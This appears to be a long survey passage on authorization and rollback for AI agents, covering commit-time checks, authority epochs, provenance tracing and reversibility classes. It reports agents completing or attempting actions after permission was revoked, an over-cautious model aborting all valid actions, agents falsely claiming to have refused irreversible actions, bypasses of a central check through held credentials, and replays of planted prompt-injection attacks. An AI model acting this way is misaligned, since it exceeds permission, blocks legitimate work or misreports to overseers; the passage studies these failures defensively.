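A notice helped every model. In matched runs, where the model had behaved identically until permission changed and the notice arrived before any write, Gemma's unauthorized completions fell from 32 of 32 to 8, and Qwen's from 14 of 22 to 3. Qwen did worse overall because it often sent the write together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it. GPT checked the status after permission changed in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

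Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, the models received a flag showing whether a prepared action was still valid and had to commit or abort without checking further. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions flagged as invalid, while GPT committed only four. But GPT also aborted all 54 valid actions, on the grounds that another check was needed.

The explanation given with a refusal affects whether a model tries the action again. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models retried. The models retried after 48.2% of blocks when the message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when the message included the current record, to 5.2% when it also explained that a required condition no longer held, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. Clear messages therefore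 leave fewer retries for the check to block, but the check is still necessary because an approval can change after the agent last looks at it.

### Enforcement in coding tasks

Santos-Grueiro also tested enforcement in longer tasks on OpenHands. In the two tasks, agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a software library, then tested and published the code. Each of the five models did both tasks twice under each of four conditions, for 80 runs. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, the live version, after the agent had read the approval. The instructions separately allowed agents to publish to staging, a test environment, if they lost the production approval.

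In the version without an approval check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish to production twelve times after a silent revocation, and all twelve attempts succeeded. With commit-time authorization, none of the attempts after a silent revocation succeeded, while all twelve legitimate publications did. When the check was in place and permission had been silently revoked, the models published to staging in eleven runs and stopped in one. None had looked up the approval status before first trying to publish. Their code passed its tests even when they had no permission to publish it, so the test results didn't reveal the revocation.

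The twelve-to-none result follows largely from the design, because only one version checked the approval. The more useful finding is that capable agents attempted the revoked action every time, then usually found the permitted alternative when the system blocked it. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed at earlier stages, so their results show little about revocation.

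Santos-Grueiro's system took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to check a justification than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The full process, including the reservation and the database write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which the system added less than one millisecond on average. These figures leave out the overhead of adding authorization to a service that previously had none. They were measured on a desktop computer and on cloud machines in the same zone, so the process would take longer between services that are far apart.

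### Authority epochs and runtime controllers

Commit-time authorization assembles the full evidence for every effect. Two later designs reduce this work by tracking changes as they happen.

In November 2026, Shajari proposed giving each agent an *authority epoch*, a number that increases only when the agent's overall authority changes. This is the version number the fence compared in the earlier trading example. Authority can change without anyone editing a policy. In one test, a trading agent's safety evidence covered only normal markets. When conditions became unfamiliar, its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the epoch moved from 1 to 2. When normal conditions returned, the limit recovered but the epoch moved to 3, so an order from epoch 1 could not become valid again.

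In a separate test, Shajari's gateway received an outdated order directly, without a queue, and refused it before it reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's color theme correctly left the epoch unchanged.

A single epoch number for the whole agent is easy to compare, but it doesn't show which permissions changed. Cutting one spending limit also cancels pending actions that the limit doesn't affect. A change to one action's approval may leave the agent's overall authority, and therefore the epoch, unchanged. For example, a compliance officer might withdraw clearance for a particular $8,000 order while the agent's $10,000 limit stays in place. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

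*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a controller that records every fact, rule and approval behind a decision. When an event changes one of them, the controller marks the decision as outdated and makes it again. In the paper's example, an AI agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. A revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before payment, so the controller holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The controller also checks immediately before payment, in case another event has arrived. If the estimate later drops back to $4,800, the old approval does not become valid again.

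Bhadane and colleagues ran the controller on 42 scripted cases. It detected all 15 approvals that later became invalid, stopping 14 actions in time and compensating for one that had already taken effect. The simpler system it was compared with deliberately never rechecked approvals, so the comparison shows that the controller works as specified, not that it beats other commit-time checks. The controller also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler system. In five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change made 74 needless new decisions, while the version that tracked only relevant facts made none.

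The designs would respond differently to changes that arrived before the invoice payment reached its commit point.

| Change before payment | Commit-time authorization | Authority epoch | Runtime controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager withdraws this approval | Refuses the payment | Needs the second version number | Holds it and decides again |
| The company cuts the agent's spending limit below $48,000 | Refuses it if the policy covers the limit | Refuses it | Holds it and decides again |
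| A clerk records the invoice as a duplicate | Refuses it if the policy requires a valid invoice | Needs the second version number | Holds it if the decision record includes the invoice's status |

### Facts that nobody declared

All three designs require someone to list the facts that matter. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when that list is incomplete. They ran sixteen kinds of database operation while another program changed the data at the worst possible moment, and compared three checks. The first blocked an action after any change in the system, the second after any change to the target record, and the third only if a declared safety condition no longer held.

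| Check | Harmful changes to declared conditions | Harmless changes | Five undeclared hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | Blocked all | Blocked all | Stopped 3 |
| Any change to the target record | Blocked all | Blocked 80% | Stopped 3 |
| Declared conditions only | Blocked all | Blocked none | Stopped none |

The most precise check allowed the most useful work but missed all five hazards that its authors had left out, including an expired approval and a storage item that another job had started to use. The cruder checks caught three of the five because those hazards also changed the target record, but missed the two that appeared only in other tables. More false alarms may be acceptable for a payment that would be hard to recover. Bhadane and colleagues likewise suggest watching a wider set of facts, or asking a person, when the relevant ones are uncertain.

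Adding a missing condition may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues added a condition to stop the database from deleting an item that another job was using. The deletion still went ahead when a job began using the item at the same moment, because the check used slightly older data. The fix was to make both programs take turns on the same record. Besanson makes the related point that combining controls does not protect against a type of error that none of them covers.

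In the invoice example, commit-time authorization would have stopped the payment only if the policy had required proof that the company still owed the money. Even then, a check for a repeated invoice number would have missed a duplicate the supplier had sent under a new number.

### Effects that avoid the check

Even a complete policy is useless if the agent can reach an outside system, such as a bank, without going through the permission check. Salas (2026) tested a central service that compares each proposed action with current rules and facts before releasing it, as described in *Authority at Commit Time*. If something relevant has changed, the agent must redo the work from current information. When all requests went through the service, its 18 commands produced 18 effects. When workers also held credentials for the outside system, they bypassed the service and produced eight more effects.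 Comparing the service's records with the outside system's revealed all eight, but only after they had happened. This method also requires the outside system's records to be complete.

Bhadane and colleagues keep the credentials in a separate connector, so the agent cannot call the bank directly. The connector must also cover the unusual routes an agent takes after an error. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a scripted test in which 112 operations relied on outdated authority. A check that did not use current authority stopped none of them. Checking current authority at every sensitive operation, including recovery steps and direct tool calls, stopped all 112 and still allowed recovery when authority was valid.

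An outside bank may not take part in an atomic check. The company can then check the approval immediately before sending the request, but a small gap remains. Zheng and colleagues measured a similar arrangement, in which one system checked authorization and another made the change. They found that 9.1% of all actions in the test were unsafe when they timed a revocation to fall in the gap whenever possible, but never more than 0.5% when changes arrived at random times. A gap can also exist on the company's side. In Salas's design, a later rule change does not automatically cancel a command that the service has approved but not yet delivered. Someone has to decide separately to cancel it.

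## Finding the past actions that a change affects

A check at the commit point cannot catch false information that every record shows as true. By the time the clerk finds the duplicate invoice at 10:07, the payment has left the bank and the shipping order has reached the warehouse. The company now has to work out which past actions depended on that invoice.

### From now on, or from the start

How far back the company must look depends on when the change takes effect. A *prospective* change applies only from now on, while a *retroactive* change applies from an earlier date, often from the start. Three invented cases illustrate the difference.

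A company's agent may pay up to $50,000 without a second approval. On September 1, the company lowers that limit to $20,000. In August the agent made nine payments between those two amounts. The new rule isn't retroactive, so all nine stand. The only doubtful payment is one that the agent approved in August but that was still in a queue on September 1. The company should have decided how to treat such payments when it wrote the rule.

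Before assigning work to a supplier, another company's agent checks the supplier's insurance certificate. In June an insurer reports that a certificate the agent accepted on March 1 is forged. The supplier was never insured, so every job the agent assigned because of that certificate needs attention, even though the agent followed its instructions each time.

In the third case, a licensing board grants an electrician a license in January, and an agent then assigns the electrician forty jobs. In June a court voids the board's decision. All forty jobs need review if the court treats the license as never having existed, but the finished jobs can stand if the license ends only from the date of the judgment. "Void" can mean either, so the company needs to get the effective date from the court. An agent that guessed the date could order forty unnecessary inspections or leave forty unlicensed jobs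 unreviewed.

### What each action has to leave behind

An auditor can trace a change through past actions only if the software recorded the basis of each action at the time. Besanson calls this basis an evidence set. It lists every record the action relied on, with its source, the date it describes, when it was retrieved, its version and how it was derived. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose also records rules and approvals. It stores the value of each input as well as its version, so an auditor can rebuild the decision later without running the model again.

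The log should keep the underlying facts as well as the agent's summary of them. Bhadane and colleagues describe an AI insurance agent that finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines and condenses them into "one material issue". If the log kept only that phrase and one of the exceptions later proved to be a mistake, a search for that exception would not find the decision. Their design keeps both the exceptions and the summary, and labels the summary as the agent's assertion.

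The company also needs to know what happened after the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. In the invoice example, the finance program would have to record that it copied its figures from the supplier's record. Otherwise, a search starting from the invoice could not reach the cash forecast. For outsiders such as the supplier, the company may know only which messages it sent them. A later section covers its duty to pass on corrections.

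### Two dates for every fact

*Bitemporal* databases record both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes one built for agents. Each update closes the old row and adds a new one, so the earlier version remains available.

Suppose the duplicate invoice arrived at 9:00 and the accounts system recorded it as a debt. By 10:08 a bitemporal database would contain these rows.

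| Statement | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval is in force | 10:00 | No end date | 10:00 | 10:07 |
| The approval is in force | 10:00 | 10:07 | 10:07 | Current |
| The company owes $48,000 on this invoice | 9:00 | No end date | 9:00 | 10:07 |
| The company owes nothing on this invoice | 9:00 | No end date | 10:07 | Current |

Both changes reached the system at 10:07, but they have different effects on the payment that the bank debited at 10:02.

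| Question about 10:02 | Answer from the records as they stood at 10:02 | Answer from the records as they stood at 10:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the approval in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the company owe the money? | Yes | No |

The approval was genuine until it ended at 10:07, whereas the debt never existed. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that a database with only one date per fact cannot distinguish a change in the world from the correction of a mistake. The 10:08 answers show which actions need attention, while the 10:02 answers show whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a similar database, treats the older answers as the ones to audit because they reconstruct what the system would have returned at the time.

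The reliability of these dates depends on their source. In the memory store for conversational agents, the database sets the recording times, but the program that submits a fact supplies the dates on which it was true, so somebody still has to establish when a certificate became false. Missing dates are also a risk. If an entry in *post-graph-rag* has no recording time, the system treats the fact as always known, which could lead an auditor to blame an agent for ignoring something it had not yet learned.

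### Tracing a false fact through its dependents

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a method for tracing such a change in programs that draw conclusions from assumptions that may later fail. Such a program stores the reasons for each conclusion. When an assumption fails, the program rechecks the conclusions that depended on that assumption and withdraws those with no valid reason left. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agents' memories, and it works for actions as well.

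Each action can have several alternative bases, and each basis can have several parts. If $\mathcal{J}(a)$ is the set of alternative bases recorded for action $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Supported}(a) \equiv \exists J \in \mathcal{J}(a).\ \forall x \in J.\ \mathrm{Supported}(x)$$

An action remains supported as long as at least one of its bases is still complete. A fact from an authoritative source counts as supported until that source withdraws it. The search has four steps.

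1. **Mark the withdrawn fact.** Here this is the $48,000 debt.
2. **Follow its dependents.** Mark everything that has a marked item in any of its bases, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
3. **Spare what has another basis.** Remove the mark from any action with a complete basis that contains no marked item. Repeat this too, because a spared action may support others.
4. **List the rest for review.**

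The table applies these steps to the invoice. It adds two invented actions, a loading-bay booking and a change of address.

| Item | Recorded basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's approval | The debt | Marked; already withdrawn |
| Entry in the accounts | The approval | Marked; review |
| Payment | The approval | Marked; review |
| Shipping order | The payment | Marked; review |
| Cash forecast | The entry in the accounts | Marked; review |
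| Loading-bay booking | The shipping order, or a delivery due from another supplier | Marked, then spared |
| Change of the supplier's address | A letter from the supplier | Never marked |

The company needs the loading bay for the other delivery anyway, so canceling the booking would do needless damage. The change would still have affected the payment if a second manager had approved it, because that approval would have been based on the same debt.

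Marking everything that might be affected before deciding what to keep prevents circular support. Suppose a budget and a cash forecast rely on each other. A program that tested them one at a time could keep each because of the other. If it marks both first, neither can be a reason to keep the other while both are marked.

An alternative basis should keep an action off the final list only if that basis was already on record and valid when the agent acted. A reviewer should judge any new justification that someone thinks of afterwards. The company can also choose not to undo an action on the list. For example, it may decide that it wants the parts and let the shipment go ahead under a new order.

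The search itself takes little computation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a system that checks conversations for claims that have lost their support, performs a similar search without calling a model, in time proportional to the number of recorded items and links.

### When the links are missing

Recording the links is much harder than following them. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by supplying the links in advance. All 100 cases had the same simple chain of three memories, so they did not test whether the system leaves an item in place if it has a second basis.

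Alternatively, a model can infer the links afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) does this in two stages for agents' memories. A scanner proposes many possible conflicts between old statements and new evidence, and a verifier checks each against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary just because both concern travel.

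However, models do not reliably keep a conclusion that still has support after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models always answered correctly at first. After the researchers withdrew the priority, the models tended to change their answer whether or not they should have. They were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same.

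Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points on average across four sets of tasks. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better. But a company that let such a model draw up the list would probably undo many sound actions. It would be better off having a program apply the sparing rule to recorded links.

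If there are no links, the company can review everything the agent did after the false fact entered the system. This is slow, but it misses less than a search through incomplete records.

### Why rollback of outside effects is rare

A complete list is useful only if the company can act on it, and few published designs help with that. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, including benchmarks and other surveys as well as systems. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after a corruption or what resources it required.

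The survey uses "rollback" for three different operations.

| Type | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Reverts something the agent has stored | Correcting its memory that the company owed the money |
| Workflow | Compensates for the finished steps of a partly completed task | Releasing stock reserved for an order that will not go ahead |
| External effect | Undoes an effect already committed outside the agent | Getting the $48,000 back |

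Ding and colleagues call external rollback the type that matters most, because nothing inside an agent can repair an irreversible effect. They also judge it rarer than the total of 27 suggests, possibly because an agent can restore its own memory from a copy but can't do the same for the money in the supplier's account. But they did not count the three types separately, so the survey doesn't show how rare each one is. The total is also uncertain, because in a check of 236 works, at least one of two reviewers saw rollback in 19, but both saw it in only 11. The shortage is probably still real, at least in published research, because the researchers made a special effort to find work on rollback.

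### The agent's own memory

Internal state is the easiest of the three to restore, but companies can easily overlook it. If the purchasing agent still remembers the invoice as valid, it may use that memory next month to approve another one. The false fact may also have spread to summaries, search indexes and saved prompts, which Ding and colleagues list as places where a deleted fact can survive. They cite a benchmark on which memory systems scored only 3% on tasks that required an update to spread to dependent entries. In another study they cite, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source was worse than an empty one, because nothing remained to show that the conclusion was wrong.

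Overwriting a false memory destroys the history. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared PACMI, which keeps a memory's original text and changes its label, with a system in which a model rewrote outdated memories. PACMI answered all questions about the past correctly, while the rewriting system answered only 42% correctly. When an agent learns that a hotel is sold out, for example, PACMI labels the old memory as superseded, a claim based on it as needing verification, and the decision that used the claim as historical only. Tracing these dependencies gave correct labels but had less effect on answers. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

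Rewriting an agent's history can also make its next actions worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through planning tasks, at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When the researchers instead altered the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, which hid the wrong value still in the system, the score fell from 50% to 44%.

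A second experiment, on tasks in everyday apps, changed both the history and the database. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| Actual state of the database | History reports that the change failed | History reports that it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 45% | 28% |
| Change present | 38% | 49% |

The models did better in both cases when the history matched the database. Pakhomov and colleagues caution that the note and the altered history in the first experiment differed in other ways besides whether they were true, including who appeared to have written them. Even so, until the $48,000 comes back, the purchasing agent's history should show the payment as made, with a note that it was a mistake and the money has not been returned.

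### What the records cost

The links take up little space. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each relies on 20 records. At 200 bytes per link, the links would take up 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. Saving a 100-kilobyte copy of every record each time would take another 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, though storing each version only once would reduce this considerably. Measurements from real systems are harder to find. Ding and colleagues note that no benchmark yet measures the extra storage and delay of designs that save the evidence before drawing conclusions from it.

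Privacy is the more serious problem. A record of everything an agent relied on can contain customers' messages, medical details and bank accounts, and the people concerned may not know it exists. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorization. They also describe a direct conflict between unalterable logs, which suit auditors, and a person's request for erasure. If a company deletes a source without tracing its copies, summaries made from it may remain. The links that help a company find the effects of a false fact can also help it find those copies.

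A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the links longer than the contents. To find the jobs that relied on a forged certificate, it needs the certificate's identifier and version, but not a copy of the certificate. Once it deletes the contents, it can still find the affected actions but may no longer be able to show why the agent's decision looked reasonable at the time. It has to choose how long to keep the contents without knowing when a change might come, since a court could void a license years after the agent relied on it.

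## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

A list of affected actions doesn't show which ones the company can undo, and the company gets the list only after the agent has acted. Permissions don't show in advance which actions can be undone. The purchasing agent had permission both to edit the supplier's record at 10:01 and to send $48,000 at 10:02. The company can restore the record by itself if it kept the earlier version, but it needs other people's help to get the money back. One permission can also cover very different actions, such as deleting a scratch file and deleting the only copy of a contract.

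Several researchers therefore propose labeling actions in advance by how far someone could undo them.

### Four classes or five

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working, and sorts actions into four classes. Waghmare and Sufi use five, which they call Reversibility Classes, and suggest an approval rule for each. The table matches the two schemes as closely as their definitions allow.

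| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Test for the Reversibility Class | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
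| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without a person |

The name "idempotent" is misleading because Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that are read-only. An idempotent action has the same result whether it happens once or twice, as their formula expresses. But they also require that the action leave the world unchanged, and their examples are reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent in the usual sense, yet it changes the record and may need undoing.

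R1 is stricter than Zhai and colleagues' category "reversible", which requires only that an exact inverse exists. Under their definition, creating a file is reversible because someone can delete it. An R1 action must also meet the three requirements for reversal from the first section: a saved prior state, the power to restore it without help, and no outside exposure. A new file no longer meets the third requirement once a customer has downloaded it. An audit log may meet only the first, since it can record an old spending limit without giving the agent the power to restore it.

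The schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. A correction is enough when the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not when it leaked a salary list. The stricter rule protects the salary list, but it also requires a person's approval to send the meeting time. A class therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of harm. A thank-you note may be harmless even though it's irreversible, and a refundable payment can leave a family short of rent until the refund arrives.

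These classes can also help after an agent has acted. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a tool for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications. When a user asks to roll back a task, the tool previews the steps it would restore and marks those it cannot compensate for, so the user doesn't mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

### The reversibility ratio

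The main conclusion of Zhai and colleagues is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Suppose a finished action $a$ conflicts with the user's new instructions. The cost of dealing with it depends on its class:

$$
\mathrm{Cost}(a)=
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } a \text{ is read-only}\\
C(a^{-1}) & \text{if } a \text{ is reversible}\\
C(\mathrm{comp}(a))>0 & \text{if } a \text{ is compensable}
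\end{cases}
$$

Here $a^{-1}$ is the exact inverse and $\mathrm{comp}(a)$ is the compensating action. If $a$ is an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions, even with a better model.

This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, since an action with no possible repair is one that nobody can repair. The proof also assumes that every compensation costs something, which the definition of a compensable action doesn't state. "Impossible" is also too strong for some actions in the irreversible class, whose repair is only too expensive. The useful part is the advice that follows, which is to change the tools instead of the model by adding cancellation functions, making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps.

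Zhai and colleagues also propose a number that summarizes a task before it starts. If $\mathcal{A}_T$ is the set of tools available for task $T$, the reversibility ratio is

$$
\rho(T)=\frac{|\{a\in\mathcal{A}_T:\ a \text{ is read-only or reversible}\}|}{|\mathcal{A}_T|}
$$

Suppose the purchasing agent has five tools, which read invoices, read supplier records, edit those records, send payments and send messages. The first three are read-only or reversible, so the ratio is 0.6. It stays at 0.6 whether the agent sends 1 payment or 60 in every hundred calls, and whether each payment is $5 or $48,000.

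Zhai and colleagues nevertheless infer that a run of $n$ actions will on average contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the mix of tools the agent calls matches the mix on its list, and the new instructions conflict with every costly action. Their benchmark doesn't fit the formula. In its scenarios, the first costly step is the ninth, and the new instructions arrive right after it. At a ratio of 0.25, the formula gives at least 6.75 costly actions among those nine, but there is only one.

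The ratio didn't closely track the difficulty of adapting either. Using simulated tools, Zhai and colleagues compared an agent that knew the new instructions from the start with one that received them midway and used their recovery method, the Revision Absorber. On a five-point quality scale, the gap between the two was 0.19 points when every tool was read-only or reversible, 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.50 and 0.44 at 0.25. Including some tools that were neither read-only nor reversible seems to have widened the gap, but increasing their share didn't widen it further.

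The share of an agent's tools that are irreversible can differ greatly from the share of its calls that are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls one at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over several calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

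### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, drafting the labels with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, which included every R1 and R2 tool, and rated 148 of them.

| Draft label | Tools | Share of registry | Reviewer chose the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
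| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are labeled R4 and only 15% are labeled R1. An agent with these tools could seldom rely on a simple undo.

The reviewer's ratings matched 75 of the 148 labels, including 58 of the 68 tools labeled R0 or R4 but only 17 of the 80 labeled R1, R2 or R3. The reviewer moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class, which matters because an agent can make R1 changes without asking. Many differences came from unstated assumptions about who might see a change and who would perform the recovery. The review was also not independent, because the reviewer, Sufi, is a coauthor, and 139 of the 148 ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches. The labels are best treated as a first draft, especially for R1 to R3.

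Many tools already carry a simpler description. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four optional hints that a server can attach to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a server leaves out the hints, the client should assume the riskier answer for each. Clients must not rely on hints from a server they don't trust, because it can mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files.

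Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own labels for 118. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints translates to R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask. Of these, 41 would require a request only under the hints, and 20 only under the registry's labels. The hints mark ten of those 20 as read-only, although the registry labels them irreversible. Because the labels held up poorly under review, the comparison can't show which description is right, but it does show that a company's choice between them would change what its agents do unsupervised.

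### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested approval rules on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action. They then checked which rules would have paused those actions for approval.

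The paper's own rule, the session guard, takes account of earlier events in the session. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list, which was empty in this test.

| Rule | Attack actions paused | Approval requests in 1,209 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
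| Ask before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The session guard paused 11 more attack actions than asking before any change did, and made only nine more requests in normal runs. But all 11 depend on the guard treating a web page fetch as a possible way to send data out, since the requested address can itself contain private information. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the guard no longer paused the extra 11. All 11 also come from one group of tasks, set in a workplace messaging system.

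The choice is reasonable, and it exposes a weakness in fixed labels, because the registry puts the same web tool in R0. But a company could add this one precaution to a simple read/write rule without adopting five classes. The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests, though Waghmare and Sufi had expected them to. The test used recorded runs, so it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether a person would have spotted the attack.

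### Searching for a way back

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program searches for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it, instead of relying on a label that somebody assigned in advance. People first write down how the tools relate to one another. In an airline system, for example, an agent can reverse a baggage change by using the same tool again and compensate for a flight change by paying the difference in price, but it cannot undo sending a certificate by email.

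The program combines these relations with the current state of the database and looks for a complete sequence of undo steps. Each relation has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that reflects how confident its author is. An exact inverse scores $w$. An undo that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensation that loses a fraction $\ell$ of the value scores $w(1-\ell)$, and an irreversible step scores zero. The sequence $\pi$ is only as good as its weakest step $u$:

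$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the action if no complete sequence scores at least 0.80. With a weight of 0.9, for example, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails. The program can instead ask the user or write a log entry, but Kang and colleagues have reliable results only for blocking. POLAR never carries out the undo steps to check that they work.

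POLAR was tested with six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecommunications company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, although customers may be entitled to them.

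In another test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline system has none, so the program blocked almost every change there. One model's score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. These tests therefore give no evidence that searching for a way to undo an action helps more than refusing nearly everything. The scores also don't measure harm, so they can't show whether the blocked actions were dangerous. When an action can't be undone, asking a person seems better than refusing outright, since people often want such actions taken.

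### How the class of an action changes

The same action can belong to different classes at different times. Suppose an agent books a $900 hotel room that it can cancel for free in the first two days, for $300 after that, and not at all after check-in. The company avoids the fee only if somebody notices a mistake within two days. If it reviews bookings once a week, it should plan for paying the $300 or being unable to cancel. The registry's records can include how long an action can be undone, but the company has to supply how long it usually takes to find errors.

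Amounts matter because R2 requires a limited cost. A company might let its agent make bookings with cancellation fees of up to $300 each. Cancelling ten such bookings could cost $3,000, so the budget should limit the running total of fees as well as the fee for each booking.

The details of a request can also change its class. Waghmare and Sufi allow rules that lower the class for a narrowly defined safe use of a tool, and any request that doesn't match keeps the higher class. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it may call a function that changes data.

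A company can sometimes lower an action's class by preparing for it. If it saves and verifies a copy of a private file before the agent overwrites the file, the edit can move down to R1. If the save fails, the edit keeps its original class. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. Restoring a copy can still erase later work, as the next section's experiments with files, Git and databases show.

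Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software in which it is taken. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases.

Even reading can cause harm. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on the agent's other tools. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on tasks where reading something can prevent a change they need to make later, and they cannot undo the reading. Such a read would fall outside R0 if whoever assigned the label knew about the effect.

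### From classes to approval rules

The suggested rules become stricter as recovery gets harder, but the released software is simpler. By default, it prompts a person for approval before R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the company's existing rules. An R4 label doesn't forbid an action that a person has explicitly approved.

These rules should run in software outside the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and only then claimed to have refused it. The "notify" part of the R1 rule shouldn't depend on the model either. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a test with reversible commands in which 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they did so. The harness can send the notice, with a link to the saved copy.

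People may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which means many were still watching. But people can't interrupt an irreversible action in time if it takes only a second. A company could let users turn off approval requests for R0 and R1 actions while keeping them for R3 and R4.

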